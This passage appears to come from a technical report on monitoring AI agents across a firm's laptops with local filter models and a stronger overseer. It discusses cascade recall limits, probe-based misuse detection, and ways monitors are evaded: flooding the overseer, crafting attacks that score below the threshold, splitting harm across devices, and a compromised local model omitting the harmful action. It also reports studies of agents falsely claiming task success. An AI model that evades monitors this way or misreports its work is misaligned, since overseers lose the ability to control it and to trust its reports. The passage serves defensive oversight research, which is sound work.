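He and colleagues also use the estimate to compare summaries of different lengths. They draw on *rate-distortion theory*, which studies how much error, or *distortion*, remains when a message carries a given amount of information, its *rate*. They define rate as the estimated bits of mutual information per token of summary, and distortion as one minus the predictor's accuracy. Distortion fell as the rate rose, then leveled off.

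#### Larger compressors or larger predictors

On LongHealth, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compressor with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%. The larger compressor's summaries were also 4.6 times as concise and carried 5.5 times as much information per token. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and 1% on FinanceBench.

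The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of a larger predictor, because it starts with a very weak compressor and an already strong predictor. Accuracy improved when the predictor grew from 1 billion parameters to somewhere between 8 and 70 billion. Still, the firm's situation resembles the one tested, since its overseer is already strong and its local models are weak. The data processing inequality also predicts that a stronger predictor will eventually stop helping if the summary stays the same.

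Their figures for a compressor's computation count only the tokens it writes. By that measure, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's summaries took only 1.3% more computation than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because the larger model wrote less. But most of a monitor's computation goes to reading, and the larger model needs nearly five times as much computation to read the same log.

When He and colleagues told compressors to write summaries of three, six or nine sentences, neither accuracy nor estimated information changed much with length. When a 405-billion-parameter Llama model could ask a 3-billion-parameter one follow-up questions over several rounds, the second round added information but the third did not.

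#### What went wrong in the summaries

He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.3%, the summary contained a wrong answer. One summary dated a patient's first heart disease diagnosis to October 1995, when the record mentioned a heart attack in 1989.
- In 33.3%, it contained no answer. Asked about a heart procedure from May 1995, a compressor described a hospital stay in 2020.
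- In 30.4%, it left out necessary details. Asked where a patient's cancer had spread, a compressor named the brain and lymph nodes but reduced the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bones to "multiple metastases".

A predictor can usually tell when a summary contains no answer, and can ask again. But it can't tell from the summary that a date is wrong, and it can easily mistake a partial list for a complete one. Perhaps two thirds of these errors would be hard to spot from the summary alone. The share could be higher in monitoring, where an overseer may have no particular question in mind and so won't notice that an answer is missing.

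### Does this carry over to oversight?

In the tests that measured accuracy, the compressor was given the question and told to include only what was needed to answer it. For FinanceBench, He and colleagues also kept only questions whose evidence was in one place, and cut each filing down to the text around that evidence. Full filings average about 120,000 tokens, so much of the searching was already done. A local model that monitors a laptop has to search the whole log, usually without being told what kind of harm to look for.

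Chu and Shen show that a sender must transmit more when it doesn't know what it will be asked. In their setup, one model held a table of yes-or-no answers and another knew which entry mattered. With 64 entries, the sender needs about 64 bits to cover every possible question. If the question comes first, six bits are enough to name the entry and one bit to answer. In their test, which limited messages to 64 tokens in total, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases. Sending as much of the table as would fit, without knowing the question, was right in 74. A more compact code removed the difference by fitting the whole table within the limit, but no code will fit a day's log into a short report.

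Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, calculated how well any method can shorten a text before a language model reads it. They define the rate as the length of the shortened text divided by that of the original, and the distortion as the average error in the model's answers. For each rate, they found the lowest distortion possible on a set of artificial texts, with and without knowledge of the question. Most existing methods fell far short of both limits. Only one method beat the limit for methods that don't know the question. It was one of their own, and it used the question and varied how much text it kept. *What to Keep, What to Forget* puts the extra space a summary needs at the entropy of the question, so a summary has to keep more when the reader's question is harder to guess.

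A summary written to answer one question may work poorly for another. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) describes an earlier memory system, TierMem, that returns to the raw log when its summaries seem insufficient. An overseer could do the same if it could tell that a summary was insufficient.

He and colleagues also tested summaries written without a question, on WildChat and FineWeb, and larger compressors again did better. But the FineWeb compressors were told to include details that could help answer "likely questions", and the factual questions were about what a page's topic was, why it mattered and how it worked. Any decent summary covers a page's topic, but the letter that reveals the forged approval is a minor detail of *provenance*, the record of where a piece of evidence came from, and hardly anyone would ask about it in advance.

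The compressors were also honest. The inequality holds for dishonest ones too, but estimating mutual information would not expose them. A compromised local model could describe an event in enough detail to identify it unmistakably, leave out the one harmful action, and get a nearly perfect score.

Most of the compressors belong to the same 2024 generation as the local models in the MinionS tests, so newer ones of the same size probably lose less information. He et al. found similar trends in a first test of Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer. The 60% gain could easily shrink as the smallest models improve, but the inequality applies to any model.

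### Information that a reader can't use

In experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-4o was 4 percentage points more accurate on LongHealth when it answered from summaries by 7- and 8-billion-parameter models than when it answered from the full records. It did better even though, by the data processing inequality, the summaries can't have contained more information about the answers than the records did.

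This is because the inequality assumes a reader who makes perfect use of what it reads. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption adds no information in the usual sense, but it makes the information usable. The paper defines usable information as how much a particular class of readers can improve their predictions by using a text, and processing the text can increase it.

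Summaries do something similar for models that handle long texts badly. Tran and Kiela point out that the inequality compares a summary with the full text, while a real model may effectively use only part of that text. A good summary can be more informative than that part. Reports could therefore help an overseer that handles long logs badly, but they won't help it detect the forged approval if they leave out the address.

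The opposite failure is also possible: a report contains the decisive information and the overseer doesn't use it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study this problem in a different setting. Their monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and tries to predict whether the answer will have some property, such as code that cheats on its tests. They prove that the reasoning can improve on what the monitor would guess from the prompt alone by only a limited amount:

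gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information about the property)

with the information in natural-logarithm units, where one bit is about 0.69. If the reasoning contains no information about the property, the gain is zero. Information about the answer in general isn't enough, since the reasoning might reveal which algorithm the code uses and nothing about cheating. The report that names one accountant fails for the same reason.

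Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy when the property is present half the time. An accuracy of 70% takes 0.119 bits, 90% takes 0.531 bits, and 99% takes 0.919 bits, so each added point of accuracy takes more information than the one before. These figures don't apply directly to the firm, where harm is so rare that a monitor can have high accuracy and low recall.

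Enough information doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy. Anwar and colleagues trace a real monitor's shortfall to two sources. An *information gap* arises when the monitor misinterprets what the reasoning implies about the answer. *Elicitation error* arises when it would judge wrongly even if given the answer, for example because its instructions define cheating vaguely. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. The firm's overseer could likewise misinterpret what a report implies about the event, or interpret the event correctly but misapply the firm's rules.

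Chu and Shen found that a model can fail to use a complete message. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model an entire table of 1,024 entries in compact code and told it which entry to look up. It got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 when given eight times as many tokens for reasoning. An overseer that misreads a complete report may therefore just need more reasoning, but more reasoning won't help if the report lacks the decisive fact.

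Anwar and colleagues' training experiments show that more information doesn't always mean better monitoring. They trained small Qwen models on three tasks that the models could cheat on, and tracked the monitor's accuracy and the estimated information that the reasoning carried about the answer. When training also rewarded the models for passing the monitor's check, accuracy and estimated information fell together on the coding and mathematics tasks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. The correlation was −0.1 on the third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language. Before using estimated information as a stand-in for its overseer's accuracy, a firm would have to check that the two move together on events whose truth it already knows.

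## What happens to events the local model never escalates?

When a local model filters events, the overseer receives nothing about the ones the model closes, so it has no reason to ask about them. Even a vague summary would let it ask for more detail.

Engineers call this arrangement a *cascade*. The local model scores every event for how suspicious it looks. If the score falls below a threshold, the local model closes the event, and normally no other model examines it. The overseer, which uses far more compute per event, judges only the rest.

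### The recall ceiling

Both stages have to catch a harmful event before anyone acts on it, so

system recall = local recall × overseer's recall on the harmful events it receives

The second number can't exceed 100%, so the whole system's recall can't exceed local recall. The table shows this for the firm with 10,000 laptops, first for familiar harm and then for a new kind that the local models recognize only half the time. In both cases, 100 of the day's 1,000,000 events are harmful and the local false positive rate is 1%.

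| | Familiar harm | New kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Local recall | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful events escalated | 90 | 50 |
| Harmful events closed unseen | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless events escalated | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total events the overseer receives | 10,089 | 10,049 |
| Harmful events an overseer with 99% recall catches | about 89 | about 50 |
| Harmful events a perfect overseer catches | 90 | 50 |

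Raising the local model's recall from 90% to 95% catches about five more harmful events a day, while replacing the 99% overseer with a perfect one catches about one more.

The overseer would have trouble noticing the drop in local recall from 90% to 50%. It receives only 40 fewer events a day, while the number of false alarms varies by about 100 through chance. It also confirms fewer incidents, which could look like good news. To measure local recall, the firm needs another source of information about closed events, such as random audits.

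Cascades are popular because false positive rates also multiply together, which reduces false alarms. If the overseer wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events it receives, the firm gets about 100 false alarms a day instead of 9,999. The real number is probably higher, because the harmless events that reach the overseer are the ones that look most suspicious.

### A first stage that can raise the alarm itself

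Google DeepMind has developed a cascade to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe its first stage, a *probe*. This is a small classifier that reads the numbers Gemini computes internally while it processes a prompt. Gemini has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. The cascade has two thresholds:

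- At or below the lower threshold, it treats the prompt as harmless.
- Between the two, it asks a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a verdict.
- At or above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as an attack without asking.

Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower test error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the exact ranking by test error is uncertain. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

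This cascade can have higher recall than Flash because the probe can catch attacks that Flash would have missed, but it can't catch an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold. In general, a cascade's recall can't exceed the share of harmful events that the first stage doesn't dismiss.

The overall test error is a poor guide to that share. Kramár and colleagues wanted very few false alarms on ordinary prompts, so they weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their chosen probe had an overall error of only 2.64%, but it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively.

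How a first stage combines its scores can also greatly affect how many attacks it misses. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, where the harmful request was next to a huge amount of ordinary code. The chosen probe missed only 3% of the long ones, because it used the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens. A local model that gave a whole day's log one average score would probably fail as the simple probe did.

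*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports on another probe, which flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Before monitoring, recorded attacks succeeded at least once for 77 of 88 kinds of misuse. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of those 77. The attacks predated the probe, so attackers who could adapt to it might do better.

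Both probes had an advantage over the firm's local models because each could use what a much larger model had computed about the text.

### Attacks that are new to the first stage

The table above is based on the assumption that local recall would fall to 50% on a new kind of harm. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured how far it falls for web attacks. In their setup, a fast model screens each request to a website and closes it, raises an alert or escalates it to a slower stage.

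They used seven families of attack, including *path traversal*, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder that the website serves, and Log4Shell, which exploits a flaw made public in 2021 in a widely used logging tool. For each test, they removed one family from the data used to train the fast model, to adjust its probabilities and to set its threshold. They measured how many attacks from the missing family the model escalated.

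Kisielewicz and colleagues started from a public collection of attacks that all arrived in the same bare request, so a classifier could separate them from ordinary traffic perfectly without using the attack text. They therefore inserted each attack into a real recorded request, and the same classifier then did no better than chance.

Each fast model had a *benign budget* of 5%, meaning it could escalate about 5% of harmless requests. For the firm, this would be about 50,000 harmless events a day, five times as many as in the table above.

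The clearest failure came from ModernBERT, a 149-million-parameter language model trained on the known attack families. It escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when its training included that family, but only 55% of the same requests when its training left it out. Across ten training runs without path traversal, the escalation rate ranged from 50% to 81%.

ModernBERT was often confident when it missed these attacks. Depending on the run, it gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar traversal attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks. A rule that escalates only uncertain cases would close most of them without escalation. A test on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem, because every run escalated at least 98.4% of those.

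The next table gives the share of attacks that each first stage escalated within the 5% budget. The recent exploits are 423 attacks on vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026.

| First stage | Parameters | Path traversal | Worst of seven families | Recent exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | undisclosed | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Clef-flash | 9 billion | 76% | 68% | 92% |
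| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 56% | 56% | 68% |
| Classifier based on short strings of characters | about 50,000 | 3% | 3% | 41% |
| OWASP Core Rule Set (handwritten rules) | none | 86% | 81% | 66% |

Jev, from TypeSafe, and Clef and Clef-flash, from Cloudflare, are *decision models*, which read a request once and return a probability, such as the probability that it is an attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues used them *zero-shot*, meaning without training them on any of the attacks, so leaving out a family of attacks couldn't change which requests they escalated within the budget. The families are public, though, and may have been in the models' original training data. Jev escalated all nine exploits for vulnerabilities that became public after its release, and Clef escalated four of five. These results are encouraging, but they cover too few exploits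 to settle whether the models can recognize attacks that weren't in their training data.

The two best models are also poorly suited to an ordinary laptop. Jev is available only as a hosted service, and Clef's 27 billion parameters would take up most or all of a typical machine's memory. Three open decision models with 151 to 421 million parameters would fit easily, but none escalated more than 23% of any family. The 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model is a more realistic choice. It dates from 2024, so a newer model of that size may do better.

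A smaller budget lowers recall for every model. At a budget of 0.1%, or about 1,000 harmless events a day for the firm, Jev escalated 82% to 97% of each family and Clef escalated 68% to 91%. At 1%, the rate in the running example, ModernBERT escalated only 35% of the unfamiliar traversal attacks. A local recall of 50% on new harm is therefore not especially pessimistic for a small trained filter.

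Kisielewicz and colleagues also tried a *conformal* rule, which sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee. On average, the rule should close at most 5% of attacks that resemble those used to set the threshold. Under this rule, ModernBERT closed 1% of known attacks but 65% of the unfamiliar traversal attacks. On a website with ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them unfamiliar traversal attacks, ModernBERT would close about 6,500 of those attacks daily and Jev about 250.

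Looking for signs of uncertainty helped little. For a given budget, escalating when a decision model gave inconsistent answers to differently worded questions caught fewer attacks than escalating on its score alone. Measuring how much a request differed from the training data raised ModernBERT's escalation of traversal from 81% to 87% in its best run, but made little difference for the other families.

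Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 2026) found an even larger loss when they screened prompts for attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Their first stage, a lightweight classifier based on words and word fragments, labeled 2,307 of 3,196 attacks from unfamiliar collections as harmless. Passing the uncertain prompts to a stronger model recovered 397 of these, so the two stages together caught about 40% of the attacks. The stronger model caught 97.5% when it read every prompt itself. It may have had an unfair advantage, because its training included disguised prompts from a pool that contained all the collections.

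Adding another lightweight stage further limits how many attacks the supervisor can catch. Kisielewicz and colleagues put a filter in front of Jev and forwarded only the most suspicious fifth of traffic. With the character-based classifier as the filter, the cascade escalated 19% of unfamiliar traversal attacks, compared with 99% for Jev alone. With the handwritten rules as the filter, 97% of traversal attacks reached the slow stage, but the cascade escalated only 73% of the recent exploits and 29% of those that bypassed a login.

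Login bypasses were hard for most of the first stages because they can look like ordinary use. For example, whether a password reset is legitimate may depend on facts that the request doesn't contain. Similarly, in the payroll transfer with the forged approval, the command to send the file is the same as in a legitimate transfer, so a filter that scores only the command can't tell the two apart.

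### Harmless look-alikes and floods

High recall in a test doesn't prove that a filter recognizes harm. The recent exploits came from a vulnerability scanner's templates, and scanner requests look different from ordinary browsing, so a filter could flag them without recognizing the attack. To measure this effect, Kisielewicz and colleagues made *benign twins* of 62 exploit requests by replacing only the attack with a harmless value, such as a search term.

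Jev escalated 37% of the twins and Clef 27%, far more than the 5% budget. Jev did respond to the attacks themselves, since it scored every exploit request above its twin. After training on exploits from 2015 to 2024, ModernBERT was much less discriminating, escalating 99% of the recent exploits but also 89% of the twins. A classifier that could not read any of the values where attacks usually appear still escalated 93% of the exploits after the same training, so these detectors had largely learned what scanner requests look like.

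The firm would face the same problem if it tested its local models with planted events. If every planted payroll theft uses an unusual file name, a filter can score well by flagging the file name. A fair test would pair each forged approval with a genuine one in the same form.

An attacker can also exploit a filter's mistakes on harmless traffic. The benign budget limits how much ordinary traffic the fast model escalates, but an attacker can send harmless requests that the model is unusually likely to escalate. Each one takes up as much of the slow stage's time as a real attack.

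Kisielewicz and colleagues padded ordinary requests with about 3,000 meaningless characters. Clef escalated 97% of the padded requests, and Jev escalated 43%. A slow stage that can examine ten requests a second would normally reach capacity at about 200 ordinary requests a second. With padded requests, it would reach capacity at about 10 a second behind Clef and 23 behind Jev. Blocking requests of that length would also block 7% of the real requests the researchers had recorded.

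At the firm, an attacker could run a script on a few laptops that performs harmless but odd-looking actions until the overseer has more events than it can read. The firm would then have to pay for more capacity, let events wait or raise the threshold. The attacker may want the firm to raise the threshold, because that lowers recall.

Attackers can also craft attacks that score below the escalation threshold. In the web tests, an automated search that could see the fast model's scores got a substantial minority of attacks past Jev and Clef. Many of the attacks that got past Jev did not work reliably when sent again, because Jev's answers vary, whereas Clef kept making the same mistakes. A model that runs on 10,000 laptops is easier to study than a secret one, since anyone with access to one of the laptops can test it as often as they like.

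### Why one device's threshold depends on the others

So far, each local model has set its threshold as if it were alone, which is a mistake when several devices observe parts of the same incident. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended detection theory to sensors that each see only some of the evidence. *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory* (Sandell, 1984) summarizes the main result for two detectors that take separate measurements and decide alone, but share one loss that depends on both decisions. Each detector's best threshold depends on the other's, so the two equations for them must be solved together.

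A simple case shows where the equations come from. Suppose two laptops observe the same incident, the overseer acts if either one flags it, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The first laptop's decision matters only when the second stays silent, because otherwise the overseer acts anyway. If the second laptop has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the first should flag a reading when

P(reading | harm) / P(reading | no harm) > (prior odds against harm) × (1 − f) / (1 − r)

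When the second laptop is a good detector, the absence of a flag from it is evidence that nothing is wrong, so a flag from the first laptop requires stronger evidence. The same formula applies to the second laptop, so the right threshold for each depends on the other's threshold.

*Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives a small example in which two identical sensors do best with different thresholds. In a laptop version of the example, harm and no harm are equally likely, and each laptop sees a log that looks normal, odd or damning. If the incident is harmless, the log looks normal 80% of the time and odd 20% of the time. If it is harmful, the log is equally likely to look normal, odd or damning. A *sensitive* laptop flags both odd and damning logs, and a *strict* one flags only damning logs.

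| Local rules | False positive rate | Harm missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensitive | 36.0% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| Both strict | 0% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| One sensitive, one strict | 20.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |

The formula gives the same answer. An odd log is 1.67 times as likely under harm as under no harm. If the other laptop is strict, this ratio exceeds the threshold of 1.5, so flagging the log is worthwhile. If the other laptop is sensitive, the threshold rises to 2.4, so flagging the log isn't worthwhile.

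The firm can use one threshold instead of calculating 10,000. Tsitsiklis proves that when many sensors of the same kind each send a yes or no about the same question, giving them all the same threshold is close to optimal, provided it is chosen to suit the group as a whole. The proof also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent given the true answer, which is doubtful when every laptop runs the same model. Without that assumption, finding the best rules is computationally intractable in general, even for two sensors.

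Most of the firm's events involve only one laptop, but the thresholds still affect each other because all the laptops share the overseer's capacity. Kisielewicz and colleagues looked at 21 websites with at least 50 harmless test requests each. Jev escalated none of the requests sent to 11 of the websites, but 88% of those sent to one whose software routinely sent a stray pair of brackets. A few laptops with unusual but harmless software could use up much of the firm's budget in the same way, unless each laptop had its own budget.

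### Deciding before or after the whole story

The local model also applies its threshold at a particular time. Suppose again that the forged approval arrives by email on Monday and the assistant sends the payroll file on Thursday. If the local model closes the email as soon as it arrives, it decides three days before the event that would make the email important.

Engineers who monitor large websites have long had a similar problem. A user's request may pass through dozens of machines, whose records of it together form a *trace*. Keeping every trace is expensive. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, part of the documentation for a widely used set of monitoring tools, describes two ways to choose which traces to keep. With *head sampling*, the system chooses as early as possible, usually by keeping a fixed percentage of traces at random. With *tail sampling*, it waits until all or most of a trace is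 available, so it can keep every trace that contains an error.

Head sampling has low overhead but loses rare events. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2022) notes that one common tool keeps 0.1% of traces by default, so it has only a 0.1% chance of recording any particular failure. Tail sampling avoids this loss, but every machine has to send all its records to a central system, which then discards most of them. This takes about 100 times the collection capacity of head sampling at 1%.

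A local model does better than random head sampling because it reads an event before closing it. But it has the same disadvantage if it decides too early, because on Monday the forged email is one approval among many. Tail sampling would solve that problem, but it would require uploading every log, which would give up the privacy and savings the firm wanted from local models.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose a compromise, *retroactive sampling*. Their system, Hindsight, records everything to memory on each machine but sends nothing until software detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response. It then collects the whole trace, including the part from before the symptom. Requests leave markers as they pass between machines, so Hindsight can find every machine that holds a piece of the trace.

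Hindsight has to work quickly because each machine may record gigabytes per second and overwrite old data within tens of seconds. The firm has far more time because a laptop that records 100 events a day, at 1,000 tokens each, produces roughly 400 kilobytes of text a day, or about 150 megabytes a year. The laptop could easily keep Monday's email until Thursday or the following year, although it might delete the email if it were compromised.

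Knowing when to look is hard. Hindsight relies on symptoms that software can detect soon after the cause, but a forged approval produces no error message. The firm could treat every payroll transfer as a trigger and have the laptop send the overseer the approval along with the command. This works for anticipated harms. For others, the trigger might come from outside, for example when the real finance director asks where the file went. The overseer could then use a stored log to reconstruct what happened, but too late to prevent it.

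### Harm that no single device can see

Some harm doesn't show up in any single device's trace, even when the trace is complete. Suppose a thief wants 2,000 of the firm's customer records. One large export would look suspicious, so the thief gets the assistants on 100 laptops to export 20 records each. Staff make about 100 legitimate exports of that size on an ordinary day. Each local model reviews only one export, which looks routine, so it doesn't escalate it.

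The firm now has 200 small exports instead of 100. If staff normally act independently, the daily number varies by about 10, so a jump of 100 is far too large to be chance. Half of that day's small exports are part of the theft. A local model with this information would give its own export a 50% chance of being harmful and escalate it. But the evidence is in the firm-wide total, which the local model doesn't have.

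A perfectly accurate local model would therefore have the same blind spot. Lowering its threshold until it escalated every small export would work in this case, but the thief could switch to another routine action.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports real campaigns of this kind, in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on its answers. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

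Anthropic identified the companies from evidence that linked the accounts, such as internet addresses and other details attached to the requests. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. Anthropic could compare the accounts because all the exchanges passed through systems it could monitor. If 24,000 devices had each classified their share of the exchanges as harmless and escalated none of it, Anthropic would have had nothing to compare.

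*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a cascade that looks for such links. It scores each request separately but keeps a record across accounts, and has a second judge compare related sessions when the pattern looks suspicious. With ten times as many harmless conversations as attacks, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, compared with 75% for a standard monitor with a similar false positive rate. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked even one of its harmful requests, so these figures overstate how much of each campaign it stopped.

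The advantage was clearer with 100 times as many harmless conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor had to interrupt 9.0% of harmless conversations, while the monitor with a shared record had to interrupt 4.3%.

The firm could get some of the same benefit without uploading its logs. Each laptop could send a daily count of the events it had closed, sorted by type, and the overseer could add them up. These counts would be enough to reveal the extra exports, and they would expose little private information. But they work only if the categories are right. If the laptops count "file operations" instead of "exports of customer records", the 100 extra exports could easily go unnoticed among tens of thousands of other operations. The overseer could also look for patterns across many summaries, as Anthropic does with summaries of summaries.

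## What do honest reports leave out or get wrong?

Escalating an event doesn't guarantee that the overseer learns what happened, because even an honest local model can describe the event wrongly or incompletely.

### Summaries of computer use

When Anthropic let its Claude models operate computers in October 2024, its safety staff had to look for harm that no single action reveals. A request to click a button might be part of testing a website, or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the company's method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*:

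1. A model writes an *interaction summary* of each exchange. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This describes the kinds of use and any possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
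3. A person reads the usage summary. If it suggests a violation, the person opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The instructions list known harms but also ask the model to flag anything else plainly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

Members of the team compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of interactions with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough to do so. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. The team found usage summaries harder to rate because these contain inferences about a whole pattern of behavior.

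The firm with 10,000 laptops could not expect its local models to do as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the most capable models of its time. The much smaller compressors that He and colleagues tested often gave wrong dates or cut lists short. Anthropic's reviewers could also open any original, while the firm's originals stay on the laptops.

Even at 98%, the summaries could miss a lot of harm. If 2% of the firm's million daily summaries left out something important, that would be 20,000 summaries, or 200 times the number of harmful events. Raters also have to know which details matter. A rater who hadn't noticed the odd letter in the sender's address would probably rate the payroll summary as complete.

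An accurate summary may not help a monitor detect harm. For the CUAHarm benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful jobs on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor. Other language models monitored the agents for misuse and caught 72% of the harmful jobs on average. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization improved this by at most 4%, which would be about two of the benchmark's 52 computer tasks.

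This is compatible with Anthropic's high ratings, because the two teams measured different things. Anthropic's raters checked whether a summary matched the original, while Tian and colleagues counted how often a monitor recognized harm. In one of their tasks, an agent had to copy image files stealthily to another folder so that someone could steal them later. The commands looked like an ordinary backup, and a monitor that read only them judged them harmless, but one that also had the instruction and the agent's reasoning recognized the theft. An accurate summary of the commands would have been just as ambiguous as the commands.

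Across nine agents, a Claude 4 Sonnet monitor caught about 76% of the computer tasks when it had the instruction and the reasoning, and about 68% when it had only the actions. The lower figure excludes tasks that the agent refused immediately. More context occasionally made monitoring worse. When an agent overheated a processor and shut down the machine, a monitor with the agent's reasoning mistook this for a routine stress test, while a monitor without it flagged the harm.

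Hierarchical summarization also had little chance to help in CUAHarm. Anthropic designed the method to find patterns across hundreds of interactions, but each CUAHarm job was a single episode, normally of at most 15 steps.

### Claims of success

A local model often has to report whether an assistant finished a task, and the easiest evidence is the assistant's own closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies how often such messages are wrong. A *false success* occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline's assistant might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

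Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which software checks the final state of the database. Models from eight families produced 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed conversations for claims of completion, such as "successfully", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Conversations with only a claim counted as false successes, those with only an admission counted as honest failures, and the rest counted as unclear. The method is crude, but its labels matched human labels for 91.5% of the 200 labeled failures checked by hand.

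Advani also used AppWorld, the set of simulated phone errands that Radovič and colleagues used to test their design. Agents in AppWorld record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels don't depend on wording.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
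| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

The AppWorld figure leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same types of agent stopped without recording a result. Counting those as failures too would lower the share of false successes to about 49%.

The share of success reports that are false matters more to an overseer. On tau2-bench, 8,146 conversations succeeded. If all of them ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false. On AppWorld, where the agents used older models such as GPT-4o, 1,425 of the 2,014 recorded successes (71%) were false.

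The rate also depended heavily on the model. On tau2-bench, false success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model produces long reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the telecom conversations, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, and only 3% of failures were false successes. A second party who can check may well discourage false claims or correct them before the conversation ends, though Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The 3% represents only 15 cases from a single domain, which may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

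### Why a judge believes confident wording

Advani then tested whether five language models could detect false success in a sample of 295 conversations. The models were scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the closing message. Giving the models the full task specification did not improve on that.

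Confident wording misleads judges partly because trusting it is usually reasonable. About 82% of all the tau2-bench conversations succeeded. Of those that ended with a claim of success, about 93% did, under the same assumption as before. A judge that trusts such claims will therefore usually be right, but it will miss nearly every false success, because every false success includes such a claim.

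In terms of odds,

odds of success after the message = odds before × P(message | success) / P(message | failure)

If an agent writes "your refund has been processed" whether or not the refund went through, the message is no evidence that it did, however confident it sounds. A judge will give the message too much weight if it treats such claims as rare after failures. To correct for this from the wording alone, the judge would need this agent's rate of false claims.

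In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite admissions of failure as confident claims of success, without changing the record of the agent's actions. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 cases each. In the other cases, the rest of the record apparently outweighed the new wording.

Wording is only part of the explanation. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, the best score was still only 0.605, so the judges were failing to use evidence they had. All five judges are more than a year old, and current models may do considerably better with the same evidence.

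A simple program can detect differences between false successes and real ones. A statistical classifier trained on word patterns in labeled conversations scored about 0.83 on new tasks. If people could review a tenth of the conversations, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

Some of the classifier's advantage could come from the labeling method, which required false successes, but not real ones, to contain certain phrases. But a version trained without the closing messages did nearly as well. The classifier also transferred poorly between airline and retail conversations, where its score fell below 0.7, so the firm would need labeled examples from its own assistants.

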